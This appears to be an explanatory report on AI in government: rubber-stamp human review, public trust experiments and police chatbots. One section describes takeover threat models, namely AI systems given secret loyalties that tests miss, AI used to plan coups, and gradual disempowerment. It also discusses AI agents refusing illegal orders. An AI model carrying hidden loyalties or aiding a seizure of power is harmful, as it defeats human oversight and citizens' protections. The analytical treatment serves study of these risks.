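In another experiment, participants imagined being a judge deciding whether to let police search a robbery suspect's home. The identification came from an anonymous informant who had seen the footage on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a facial recognition program. In each version the source's confidence was 75%. Support for the warrant was as high with the program as with the eyewitness, and about 5% higher with either than with the informant. The program's equal standing with the eyewitness is not very reassuring, since identification from mugshots is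 itself unreliable.

In the last experiment, participants chose a sentence for a defendant with no criminal record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but participants learned that a prosecutor, a probation officer, a judge or an algorithm had recommended two. Their sentences were closer to two years when the recommendation came from the prosecutor or the probation officer. The judge and the algorithm had about the same influence. Participants may have been more willing to let an algorithm predict behaviour than choose a sentence. But a prosecutor who asks for leniency is unusually persuasive, so the comparison does not settle whether they were.

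These professionals neither rejected algorithms nor just copied them. The results probably make human review look better than it is in a busy office. No real person faced prison, and participants had no queue of files to clear. In the prediction experiment, participants had to give their own estimate before they saw the advice. An official who opens a file and finds the score on the first page may never form an independent view. The experiments also date from the autumn of 2022, before most professionals had used a language model.

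### When review is a formality

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to speed up rulings on unemployment benefits. A tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, analyse the claim and recommend a decision, which a human referee would then review. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

A referee can check in five minutes that a draft reads well, but can hardly check that it fits a long transcript. The procedure also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because a referee who agrees just signs the decision, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation might be a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but a tired referee could easily see it as a reason to sign.

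Review is a formality when the reviewer has no realistic chance of reaching a different result. She may lack the time or the authority, or see only the information the software used. HMRC's temporary staff were in much the same position once the department dropped its payroll check. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, can't achieve much under such conditions.

How often reviewers overrule the software doesn't show whether they are really evaluating its rulings. Suppose a tool gets 10 of every 100 rulings wrong, and two reviewers each reverse nine. One reverses only wrong rulings, which leaves one mistake. The other reverses nine at random, which on average corrects about one mistake and creates about eight, leaving roughly 17. Their reversal rates are identical, but the second reviewer leaves more mistakes than the tool made on its own. An office could tell them apart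 by slipping files with known errors into their work and seeing which ones they catch.

A referee who passes that test keeps the decision partly human, because her judgment can change the result. But she may not improve the result if the tool is accurate enough. The strongest reason to keep her in the job may then be that she would refuse to carry out some orders.

### Officials who can refuse

No ruler can personally collect taxes, guard prisons and arrest opponents. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days.

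Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can withhold their cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines could do those jobs, a leader might replace the people with systems loyal only to him. This might not even need to happen openly, since someone involved in building the systems could give them secret loyalties that tests fail to detect. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup. These scenarios all depend on AI that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry.

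Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, governments have less reason to attend to what people want. Elections may continue, but voters lose the bargaining power that backed their votes. Nobody has to intend this result, because each replacement can make sense to the office that makes it.

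Oil states offer a partial comparison, because a government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers. Many such governments are autocratic, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive when citizens lose some economic leverage. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its police and courts.

Schmitz and Bryson think officials' moral agency serves a bureaucracy in two partly conflicting ways. Officials respond to reward and punishment, so a government can make them carry out the law predictably. But they also differ in their moral outlook, which helps the state remain stable through periods of extreme policy. A ministry run by identical agents might carry out the law better but be less likely to survive a bad government.

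One objection to relying on human officials to refuse bad orders is that they usually obey. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of a Polish village. The commander allowed men who did not feel up to it to step out, but only about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once. Officials also refuse for bad reasons. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing all marriage licences to avoid issuing them to same-sex couples.

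The check can work even when most people obey, because a plot may fail if only a few refuse or talk. If each participant independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five participants and about 98% with 200. Real people influence each other, so the true figure for a large group would be lower, and exposure doesn't always stop a coup. A few refusals achieved little in Browning's battalion, because the rest of the state supported the crime. The check works better against a secret or contested seizure of power than against an established tyranny.

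If the 200 people were replaced with 200 copies of one model, the copies would tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so their number would add little protection. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than the people it replaced, but if someone had corrupted it, all 200 posts would be compromised at once.

### Machines that refuse

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever they worked for. Agents in high-stakes settings such as government would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but language models can already read and reason about laws as written. The law would place duties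 directly on the agents without necessarily giving them rights.

This would help most against a clearly unlawful order, such as an instruction to arrest opposition candidates without grounds. It would help less if the law were uncertain, or if the ruler had changed the law or controlled the courts that interpret it. It would have done little for Maria, because HMRC's scheme was lawful.

Anthropic uses a broader standard in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. In judging legitimacy, it should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether the power remains subject to real checks, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. This standard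 could cover a seizure of power that was formally legal.

The broader standard requires judgements that are more open to dispute. A government that postpones an election during an epidemic may be protecting voters or its own hold on power, and a model's answer would depend partly on how a private company had trained it. The constitution also generally gives priority to not undermining human oversight, so Claude may decline to take part but should not sabotage the people who overrule it. A determined government could turn to another company or train its own model. Voluntary rules at one company therefore cannot replace the refusals of thousands of officials.

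A machine's refusal has no democratic mandate either, since nobody elected the model or its developer. A company that decides what its model will refuse could block a lawful policy in every office that uses the model. Nobody elected the soldiers in Moscow, but their refusal was their own, they risked punishment for it, and it bound nobody else. A refusal that a company builds into a widely used model is more like a rule, so it needs the same kind of authority as a rule.

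This objection is weaker against law-following agents, because they refuse on the basis of laws that a legislature passed, and courts can correct them when they misread those laws. If the legislature also required such agents in government and decided who could overrule a refusal, the refusal would carry out a democratic decision. Anthropic's standard is harder to authorise in advance, because it is meant partly for cases where the law has failed. It is easiest to defend when it covers only extreme cases that hardly any democratic mandate could justify, such as helping someone take absolute control of a country.

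Declining to help is also a smaller power than giving orders. If an agent wrongly refuses to process a lawful deportation, officials can process it themselves and answer for it in court. But they can do this only while the office still employs people who know how to do the work. Once those people have gone, the agent's refusal becomes a veto, and if it obeys, nobody else is in a position to refuse.

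## Do people trust a government more or less when it uses AI?

To learn what people think of a government that replaces officials with software, researchers have mostly asked them to imagine one. In a 2025 British experiment, people trusted the government more after reading that AI had made its offices faster, but less if they also read that nobody could check the AI, challenge it or manage without it. On average, they felt less in control after reading any of the descriptions that involved AI.

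### Failure by success

The study uses principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to analyze delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. A homeowner who hires a builder may be unable to judge the work, may come to depend on the builder, and may struggle to get mistakes fixed. Voters have always had these problems with officials. When officials hand a task to software, they have the same problems with the software, and voters are one step further from the decision.

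The theory points to three risks when a state uses AI. People may be unable to find out how the software reaches its decisions (opacity). The state may lose the staff and knowledge it would need to take the task back. People may also have no practical way to challenge a decision and have it changed.

The researchers call the danger "failure by success". An office uses AI for routine work, and when that goes well, it gives the AI more work and lets experienced staff go. The savings are visible at once, but the risks build slowly. By the time something goes wrong, the office may have nobody left who could do the work by hand. The researchers predicted that trust would rise with the early gains and fall once people understood the risks.

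### Five versions of the same office

To test this, they recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the British population in sex, age and political affiliation. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

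Each person read one description of a tax office, one of a welfare office and one of a court deciding on bail. For each of these, the researchers assigned one of five versions at random. The tax versions ran as follows:

- Human officials check returns by hand. The work is tedious, they sometimes make mistakes, and refunds can take a long time.
- An AI system checks each return in seconds and spots typing errors. Refunds arrive sooner and costs fall.
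- The AI brings the same benefits, but the office has laid off many of its auditors. When the system made errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody left could find the cause.
- The AI brings the same benefits, but officials sign its assessments without reading them. It also handles the first objection, and taxpayers get a human review only if they go to court.
- The AI brings the same benefits, but it gives no reasons and its manufacturer will not disclose how it works. Critics suspect that it favours the wealthy.

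After each description, people rated two statements about trust in government and two about losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Description | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and no practical way to challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

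Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, a moderate effect that still left trust below the middle of the scale. Adding a paragraph about a risk lowered trust by about a full point, so people trusted the government less than if it had kept its slow human office. Which risk they read about made little difference.

The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about as much as now. Among people who had read about human officials, 45% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who had read about the benefits of AI. The researchers think the AI described had already met most of the demand, but the description may also have put some people off. In each group that had read about a risk, between 66% and 71% wanted less.

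It is harder to explain why people felt less in control when they had read only about the benefits of AI. The researchers suggest that AI in government feels alien because it is impersonal. Another possible reason is that people may have thought the government would become dependent on AI. In the study's pre-test, with 301 other people, agreement that the government could no longer function without AI was 0.81 points higher among those who had read only about the benefits than among those who had read about human officials. The text about the benefits had not mentioned dependency, so its readers seem to have inferred it.

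The effects differed between the three services that these averages combine. For welfare, the benefits of AI raised trust by 0.67 points, more than for tax or bail. The warnings about dependency and about challenging decisions lowered it by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, which was not statistically significant. In the welfare description, human officials took four to six weeks to process a standard application, and sometimes several months. People may be more willing to accept the drawbacks of AI when the alternative is a long wait for money that a family needs now.

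### Speed, faults and the machine itself

These results do not isolate the effect of AI. The human offices in the descriptions were slow and made mistakes, while the AI offices in the second version had no faults. Nobody read about a fast human office, so people may have been rewarding speed, whether it came from humans or AI. One of the two statements used to measure trust was that the government makes "quick and good decisions". Someone who had just read that refunds now arrive much faster had reason to agree, even if they trusted the government no more in other respects.

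The descriptions with risks have the opposite problem, because they describe an office that is already failing rather than warn about what might go wrong. The tax text about challenging decisions ends by calling the office "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and the text about dependency describes errors that have already happened. A human office that signed assessments without reading them and sent anyone who objected to court would surely lose trust too. People clearly dislike these faults, but the experiment cannot show that they dislike them more when the office uses AI.

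The experiment also could not show success turning into failure, because that is predicted to happen over years and the experiment compared people's reactions to different texts within minutes. None of the participants had lived with a system that worked well and then learned about its weaknesses. In real life, people might get used to a system that treats them well, or they might notice its faults long before the government does.

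The experiment does show that a favourable impression can be fragile. The higher trust score came from people who had heard nothing about appeals, lay-offs or trade secrets. An office that really had those faults could keep the higher score only by saying nothing about them, but publicity requires it to disclose them. A government that cites high trust in its AI therefore also has to show what people knew when they answered.

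### AI that decides and AI that advises

Most public bodies that use AI say that an official still decides. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) examines whether this matters to the public. It builds on an April 2019 experiment by Lünich and Starke, in which 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Some read that politicians decided, as they do now, some that an AI system decided alone, and some that an AI system made proposals for politicians to pass.

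Everyone saw the same pie chart of the budget, then rated the process and its result on five-point scales. The table shows how the two arrangements with AI compared with politicians deciding alone.

| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to have a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Likelihood of reaching its goals | No clear difference | −0.22 |
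| Acceptance of the decision | No clear difference | −0.35 |

AI did worse than politicians on results. People were less willing to accept an identical budget when AI alone had drawn it up. Lünich and Starke had expected the opposite, because people often think of computers as objective and accurate. When politicians made the final decision, most of the disadvantage disappeared, but people still thought that citizens had less of a say than in the existing process, which scored only 1.90 out of 5 on that measure.

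In the newer experiment, Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed sites using technical data and information about what local people would accept. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. The regional authority approved the proposals in both versions. People rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on citizens' chance to have a say, but rated the two about equally on fairness, results and acceptance.

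This is a fairly good result for AI, because a citizens' council exists to give people a say and few planning procedures include such a council. Lünich and colleagues point out that they compared two whole arrangements and did not measure the effect of AI alone. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with an ordinary procedure. They also showed half the participants a statement by the economics minister that described energy as a weapon, to see whether a threat would make people more willing to accept AI. The statement made no detectable difference, but many Germans were probably already aware of the threat in the summer of 2022, when Russian gas supplies were failing.

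In the experiments on the budget, the wind turbines and the British offices, AI reduced people's sense of influence or control even when they read nothing bad about it. Because the three settings have little in common, together they make the finding more credible than any one experiment could. The effects were modest, and the British participants answered questions about control over government in general, while the German participants answered questions about a say in one process.

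The German participants who read that politicians or an authority had the final say were not told how often these decision-makers would depart from the AI's proposals. Trust fell sharply in the British descriptions where officials signed without reading. So a human signature probably reassures people only while they believe the signer has really considered the decision. An office that reviews decisions only as a formality may receive undeserved trust for a while.

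Both German experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although one of the articles appeared in 2026. Few participants can have had much experience with software that answers questions in fluent prose, so they may have imagined something like a calculator or an AI from a film. The results are useful for comparing one arrangement with another, but the scores are weak evidence of what Germans think now.

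### Data, stakes and mistakes

Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* examined what makes a particular decision seem legitimate. It used factorial vignettes, short descriptions in which researchers vary several features at random to measure each one's effect. The features were the kind of decision, the procedures for governing it, the data behind it and whether it led to errors.

According to Lünich and colleagues' summary of some of the results, people thought decisions less legitimate when they relied on general data from the internet than on data gathered for the purpose. This fits the complaint that HMRC's use of airline records was "function creep". Airlines had collected the records for travel, and many people would object to a tax authority searching them even if they had been accurate.

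Waldman and Martin also found that mistakes by humans reduced perceived legitimacy more than mistakes by algorithms did. This can be consistent with research on "algorithm aversion", in which people become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it fail, because blaming somebody is different from deciding whom to rely on next time. A claimant might be angrier with a careless clerk than with a faulty program, because the clerk could have taken more care, and still prefer that a clerk review her next claim.

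In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, a companion study of decisions by companies, Martin and Waldman (2022) tested some procedures firms already use, such as notices that an algorithm is involved and statements assessing its impact. These generally did not make decisions seem more legitimate. Governments rely on similar documents. A notice can still be useful, because people can't challenge a system they don't know exists, but officials should not expect it to reassure people.

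The evidence on high-stakes decisions is contradictory. Lünich and colleagues cite work by Araujo and colleagues in which people judged automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-stakes areas such as health and justice. They also cite Nagtegaal, who found that people thought humans fairer than automated systems for highly complex decisions. Part of the conflict may be explained by the difference between stakes and complexity. For example, sentencing someone for a routine offence can be simple even when it means years in prison, and a very complicated planning application may matter little to most people.

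### Explanations that raise trust

Explanations seem to help more reliably than notices. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) separates two parts of transparency: accessibility, which means that outsiders can inspect an algorithm, and explainability, which means that people can understand why it produced a result. The experiment used a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation raised trust, but accessibility mattered less.

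*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the test and confirmed that explanations raise trust, but it found that accessibility mattered as well. FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies therefore lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The two studies disagree only about accessibility, the less important half of the original finding. Few people will ever read an algorithm's code, but some may trust an office more because journalists and experts can read it.

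It is less clear that people respond to an explanation's content. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments on a police system that gives citizens recommendations, that explanations in any form increased trust. The paper suggests people may value the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation is like.

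De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that a limited form of transparency, in which officials justify decisions without disclosing how the whole system works, could be enough for people to see those decisions as legitimate, and would avoid some of the harm that full transparency can do. This is sensible advice if the justifications are true. But a letter from Anna's job office giving reasons that played no part in its decision would probably raise her trust as much as an honest one. A rise in trust is therefore not evidence that the office has met the demand for reasons.

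Other experiments suggest that more human oversight and a chance to be heard can also make automated decisions seem fairer. Tyler's work on procedural justice would predict both effects.

### Who is willing to accept it

People's opinions of a government's AI depend mostly on views they already hold. In the wind turbine experiment, the procedure for choosing sites began with either software or a citizens' council. People who trusted politicians gave both procedures higher ratings, as did people who trusted AI. The best predictor of whether people thought the process was fair was their attitude to wind power. Those who wanted more turbines tended to approve of either procedure.

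Many people seem to judge whether a procedure is fair by its result, so a fair procedure alone may not be enough to win acceptance. An agency could therefore get good ratings by first using AI in popular programmes, such as faster refunds, but learn little about how people would react to the same technology in fraud investigations. Wenzelburger, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, similarly argue that people judge an algorithm as part of the social setting in which the state uses it.

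In a comparison of the United Kingdom and Japan, people who trusted government were consistently more supportive of AI in public administration. Trust in other people mattered less. Support was also higher among those who thought AI beneficial and felt confident with digital technology, and lower among those who feared AI. The Japanese were more supportive overall but also more cautious, while opinion in Britain divided more along ideological lines. A comparison of two countries cannot show which features of either explain the difference, but it gives reason not to assume that British or German results hold everywhere.

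If trust in government comes first, AI is unlikely to restore trust in a government that has lost it. A possible exception is among people who see few officials like themselves. Miller and Keiser (2021) studied whether they might prefer an automated decision to a human one. This is plausible because someone who expects prejudice from a clerk has less to lose by dealing with a machine. It also fits the evidence from Britain and Japan, since people can distrust the officials they deal with more than the government that employs them. But the machine may have learned from those officials' past decisions, in which case a preference for it would be based on a mistake.

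People also see different strengths in AI and human decision-makers. Lünich and colleagues cite research on the American tax authority in which Ingrams and colleagues found that people saw AI as more competent, and human decisions as more sincere and benevolent. A single question about trust would not capture this difference. A taxpayer waiting for a refund mostly needs competence, but one asking for more time to pay because of an illness also hopes for kindness.

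Broad polls can mislead for the same reason. In a German survey, only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. Yet participants in the wind turbine experiment thought an AI-supported process was as fair as one with a citizens' council. People asked about AI in politics may picture a computer replacing the chancellor, but they seem to judge the specific arrangement when asked about a map of possible sites that an authority has to approve.

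### What a trust score measures

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12% on survey experiments. More than a quarter were about the United States, and only 21 works dealt with public administration. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. Researchers use the word with meanings that range from the reliability of a machine to confidence in an institution.

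In the British experiment, trusting the government meant agreeing that it makes quick and good decisions and always acts in its citizens' best interests. Neither statement is about whether the government has the right to decide or whether people ought to comply. Someone could think the government slow and selfish and still accept that the tax office may collect taxes, or admire its efficiency but deny that Parliament authorised what it was doing. The items on lost control are closer to legitimacy because they concern who holds power, but they too are about the country in general.

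The scores are also unlikely to reflect settled opinions. The typical participant rated the same government three times in a survey that took six and a half minutes, and real trust in government does not change by a point every two minutes. The descriptions asked people to imagine how their country worked, so they probably rated that imagined country rather than the real one. The experiment is therefore a fair test of which features of a system people dislike, but a poor guide to how much trust in the actual British government would change.

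Online panels may also make the public look more favourable to AI than it is, if confidence with technology increases support for AI as it did in Britain and Japan. People who answer online surveys for small payments are likely to be more comfortable with computers than the average benefit claimant, and the people with most to fear from a welfare algorithm are probably among the least likely to take part.

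Researchers can measure what people do instead of what they say. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment without AI. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations picked at random. They could give up some of their earnings to vote on the organisation instead. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax.

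They seemed to value having a say for its own sake, but most of them believed, correctly, that other people would vote for their own preferred organisations. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. If citizens in general are like this, a government whose AI served them well might lose little support by giving them less control. But Pettit and other defenders of democratic control think the government would still need to give citizens that control, because people are entitled to it even when they would happily sell it.

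The same design could test the British finding. Participants might pay tax to an office run either by people or by equally fast and accurate software, with or without a working appeal. If they cheated more when software ran the office, that would be stronger evidence against using the software than a lower score on a questionnaire.

### Evidence from real services

There is far less evidence from people who have dealt with a public body's AI. The main categories of method that Biały and colleagues report include interviews and social media analysis, but no category covers experiments in working public services. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Flint's residents pressed for humans to make the decisions about their water pipes even though a model found bad pipes far more often, so accuracy was not enough to win their acceptance. But Flint's officials had earlier exposed the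 city to lead in its drinking water, so residents had reasons to distrust them that had nothing to do with software.

Cases like this also tend to come to light because something has gone wrong. A system that pays the right people on time doesn't lead to lawsuits or headlines, and its users may not know it exists. Complaints are not a reliable guide either. HMRC wrongly suspended thousands of payments, but complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise.

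An agency could learn more by introducing a system in some offices before others, choosing those offices at random. It could then compare how many people appealed, replied to letters, paid on time or gave up a valid claim. It would also need to ask people how the agency had treated them, because fewer appeals might mean either that people found the decisions fair or that they saw no point in arguing with a computer.

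## How do people respond to a police chatbot instead of an officer?

Contacting the police used to mean talking to somebody. In the 1988 British Crime Survey, 23% of people had approached an officer in the street in the previous 14 months, and 26% had telephoned a police station. By 2020, only 1% of people in England and Wales had approached an officer in the street in the past year, and 6% had dealt with the police by phone. *'To whom am I speaking?'* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and describes how British forces have moved contact online, where a chatbot may now reply. The forces hope this will save money and raise public trust, but little research has examined whether it raises trust.

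### Why contact matters

On the relational account, fair treatment makes people more willing to accept police authority because they take it as a sign of their standing in the community. Most people care about belonging to their community or nation, and police officers represent it. An officer who listens politely to someone shows her that she belongs and that her troubles matter, while a dismissive officer suggests the opposite. On this account, a woman who reports a stolen bicycle wants the bicycle back or a reference number for her insurer, but she also wants someone who represents the community to acknowledge that she has been wronged.

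A machine may not be able to convey this message. Bradford and colleagues suggest that the message may depend on people seeing officers as moral agents, who can recognise other people's feelings and worth. In research they cite, people thought machines were less likely than humans to have a sense of right and wrong. If people see a chatbot that way, its "I'm sorry to hear that" may mean nothing to them. A force could then use software to treat everyone courteously and even-handedly, but gain little of the perceived legitimacy that the same treatment by officers would bring.

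But a chatbot might also convey respect the way a letter does. A considerate letter from the police can show respect because the force sent it, even though nobody thinks the paper itself respects them.

### One chat with two names

Bradford and colleagues tested whether it matters who replies when someone reports a crime to the police. In September 2023, they recruited 640 people in the UK through Prolific. Each read about Jane, who comes home to find either graffiti on the property or her flat burgled, and reports it by live chat. Half read that she was talking to Robin, a human operator, and half to an AI called Bobbybot. The chat was worded the same way for both operators. It ended with the operator either promising to send an officer as soon as possible or just recording the information.

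Participants rated how fair the conversation was using nine statements, including that the police treated Jane with respect, acted impartially and listened to her. They also rated how fair the outcome was, how clearly the police had explained what they would do, whether the police had relied on facts, and how satisfied they would have been in Jane's place.

Robin scored higher than Bobbybot on every measure. People rated his conversation 0.32 standard deviations fairer, a modest difference. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical reader of Robin's chat rated it fairer than about 63% of Bobbybot's readers rated theirs. The gap in ratings of the outcome was 0.27 standard deviations. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great with Robin for clarity and 1.5 times as great for relying on facts, where the researchers had expected Bobbybot to do better.

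The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in how people judged Jane's treatment or the operator's neutrality. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because Robin scored better on a scale that includes statements about both. But the researchers combined the scale's nine statements into one score, so the results do not show how large the gap was for treatment or neutrality alone.

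The true gap may also be somewhat smaller. Everyone who read Bobbybot's chat knew it was a machine, but 65 of the 320 people who read Robin's chat thought he was one too. The researchers excluded these 65, who may well have been the people who found the chat most mechanical. If their ratings matched those of Bobbybot's readers, including them would reduce the gap from 0.32 to about 0.26. As chatbots become more common, more people may assume that any text chat is automated, and human operators could lose their advantage.

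The researchers expected people to prefer a human more strongly when the crime was serious. The gap in perceived fairness between conversations with a human and with a chatbot was 0.39 for burglary and 0.25 for graffiti, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance. For burglary, sending an officer raised the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.69 standard deviations, more than twice as much as having a human operator instead of a chatbot. People thought the outcome was fairer when a chatbot sent an officer than when a human only recorded the burglary.

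### Whether a machine's politeness counts

In a second experiment in *What do the public expect from online crime reporting?* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2024), 648 people read a polite or a curt chat in which Jane reported a burglary. The polite operator said how sorry it was to hear what had happened, and asked her to take her time and give as much detail as she was comfortable with. The curt one went straight to "basic details" and told her to focus on the important parts. People noticed the difference whether the operator was a human or a chatbot. Politeness made them more satisfied with the human, but had little or no effect on their satisfaction with the chatbot.

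This supports the relational account better than the first experiment does. In the first experiment, people also found identical sentences clearer when they came from Robin, although an explanation can be clear without moral recognition, so a general dislike of chatbots could have lowered all of Bobbybot's ratings. But dislike alone does not explain why people noticed a chatbot's courtesy and were no more satisfied because of it. The relational account explains this by treating courtesy as important because it is a sign of respect, and people may doubt that a chatbot respects them.

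People still seem to care whether a machine treats them fairly. In the first experiment, people who thought the conversation was fairer also thought the outcome was fairer, and this link was about as strong for Bobbybot as for Robin. This is only a correlation, and someone in a generous mood may rate both the conversation and the outcome highly. Perhaps clear explanations and consistency also matter whoever provides them, while warmth matters only from a person. If so, a police force should spend more effort on what its chatbot explains than on how friendly it sounds.

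Participants in both experiments judged how the police treated a fictional woman who had been burgled. A real victim might care more than they did about getting a human reply, or about getting a fast one.

### The trust people bring with them

In *When trust turns digital*, Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2025) studied online reporting without a chatbot. They asked 638 people in the UK to imagine reporting a crime through a police website, and randomly varied the crime, the reason for reporting it, what people had just read about the police, and the email they received afterwards.

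In *Evaluation of the Merseyside crime reporting 'portal'*, Bradford, Chan and colleagues (2024) varied the crime and the reason for reporting it. The crime was either smashed windows or repeated littering, and the reason was either to claim on insurance or to do the right thing. The researchers used real news stories about Merseyside Police to raise or lower trust. Some participants read about an officer who dived into the river Mersey to rescue a woman. Others read about the force's apology to a woman who had been put off making a sexual assault complaint.

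Both emails told people that an investigator had looked carefully at the case and that the police had closed it because they were unlikely to identify anyone. The fuller email also expressed regret, explained how the report might still help the police, and invited people to ask how the police had decided.

Most people found the website fair and efficient. Those who had read the favourable stories rated it more highly and were more willing to support online reporting, though the website was the same. The fuller email also increased support. The crime and the reason for reporting it had no measurable effect.

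There is no good evidence that a fair email helps distrustful people more than others. The researchers' 2024 slides had suggested that it helps make up for low trust, but Jackson and colleagues report no such interaction in the published article. A force with a bad reputation should still send considerate emails, but it cannot expect them to make up for low trust.

The result partly supports the comparison with a letter, because the police can apparently show respect in writing, without a conversation. However, both emails carried a person's name, Pam Smith, and the fuller one gave more information as well as more sympathy. If a force used software to write such emails and signed them with a human name, it might win the same support by misleading people about who had considered their case.

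### Where people preferred the machine

An experiment about airports had the opposite result. In *Procedural Justice Concerns and Technologically Mediated Interactions with Legal Authorities*, Saulnier and Sivasubramaniam asked 278 people to read about a traveller whose encounter with a border agent led to a further search. Participants thought both the treatment and the outcome were fairer when the agent was a machine. They also thought the traveller had a worse experience when the traveller was from a racial minority and another country.

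The difference may lie in what Jane and the traveller want. Jane has asked for help and hopes somebody will take her side, while the traveller has asked for nothing and mostly wants not to be treated as a suspect. If a machine cannot show respect, it cannot show contempt either, so being picked out by one may be less insulting than being picked out by an officer. Travellers may also worry that an officer is prejudiced. *Surveillance as Communicating Relational Messages* (2017) drew on participants' accounts of encountering surveillance at Toronto's Pearson airport and found that travellers do pay attention to such concerns.

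Traffic enforcement doesn't fit this explanation as well. A speeding driver is also a suspect, but Bradford and colleagues cite research in which people thought automated traffic enforcement was less fair than enforcement by officers, even when the machine was more accurate. Drivers may value the chance to explain themselves to an officer who could let them off, whereas a traveller facing a search has little to explain. This is a guess, and the relational account is less informative if it can explain a preference for either humans or machines after the fact. A better test would use one police force and one chatbot, and vary only whether the person was asking for help or under suspicion.

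### Police assistants in use

Bobbi, the Thames Valley and Hampshire police chatbot, has a narrower role than the fictional Bobbybot. It answers common questions using information from the two forces and can pass a conversation to a human operator. People cannot use it to report a crime or an emergency, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). The forces still offer phone lines, online forms and front counters.

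Some people use the police chatbot Bobbi even in emergencies. In Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026), the forces said that in its first six months Bobbi identified at least one high-risk incident a day that needed escalation. In one case, a young person used it during a domestic incident because it was not safe to speak on the phone, and a human operator sent officers. The forces' digital chief, Mike Lattanzio, said that Bobbi also helps people who don't want to be a burden or are unsure whether a problem is worth reporting. A chatbot may suit them because it cannot think badly of them.

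These cases are encouraging, but a count of the dangers Bobbi flagged does not show how many it missed. The workload figures are also hard to interpret. In December 2025 the supplier, Salesforce, announced in *UK Police Forces Transform Citizen Support with 'Bobbi'* (2025) that Bobbi was resolving "up to 90%" of non-emergency queries. By July 2026 the forces put the share of conversations resolved without staff at about 45%. They also reported about 200 conversations a day. At that rate Bobbi would resolve roughly 33,000 conversations a year, but the forces said it was supporting the equivalent of about 14,000 public contacts a year. Perhaps many of its users would not otherwise have contacted the police. A conversation can also end without staff because the person gave up, and none of these figures measures whether people got the right answer or felt that the police had treated them well.

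Other forces have gone further. *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system* (Elworthy, 2026) describes a pilot called Citizen Assist, which lets people report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with an AI. This is much closer to what Bobbybot did. The Chatham-Kent police in Ontario have introduced an AI-assisted tool for reporting non-emergency incidents, according to *CK Police Utilizing AI For Reporting Non-Emergency Incidents* (CKXS, 2026). Some American departments use AI to answer phone calls. *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reports that police in La Mesa, near San Diego, use a voice assistant on their non-emergency line to reduce waiting times.

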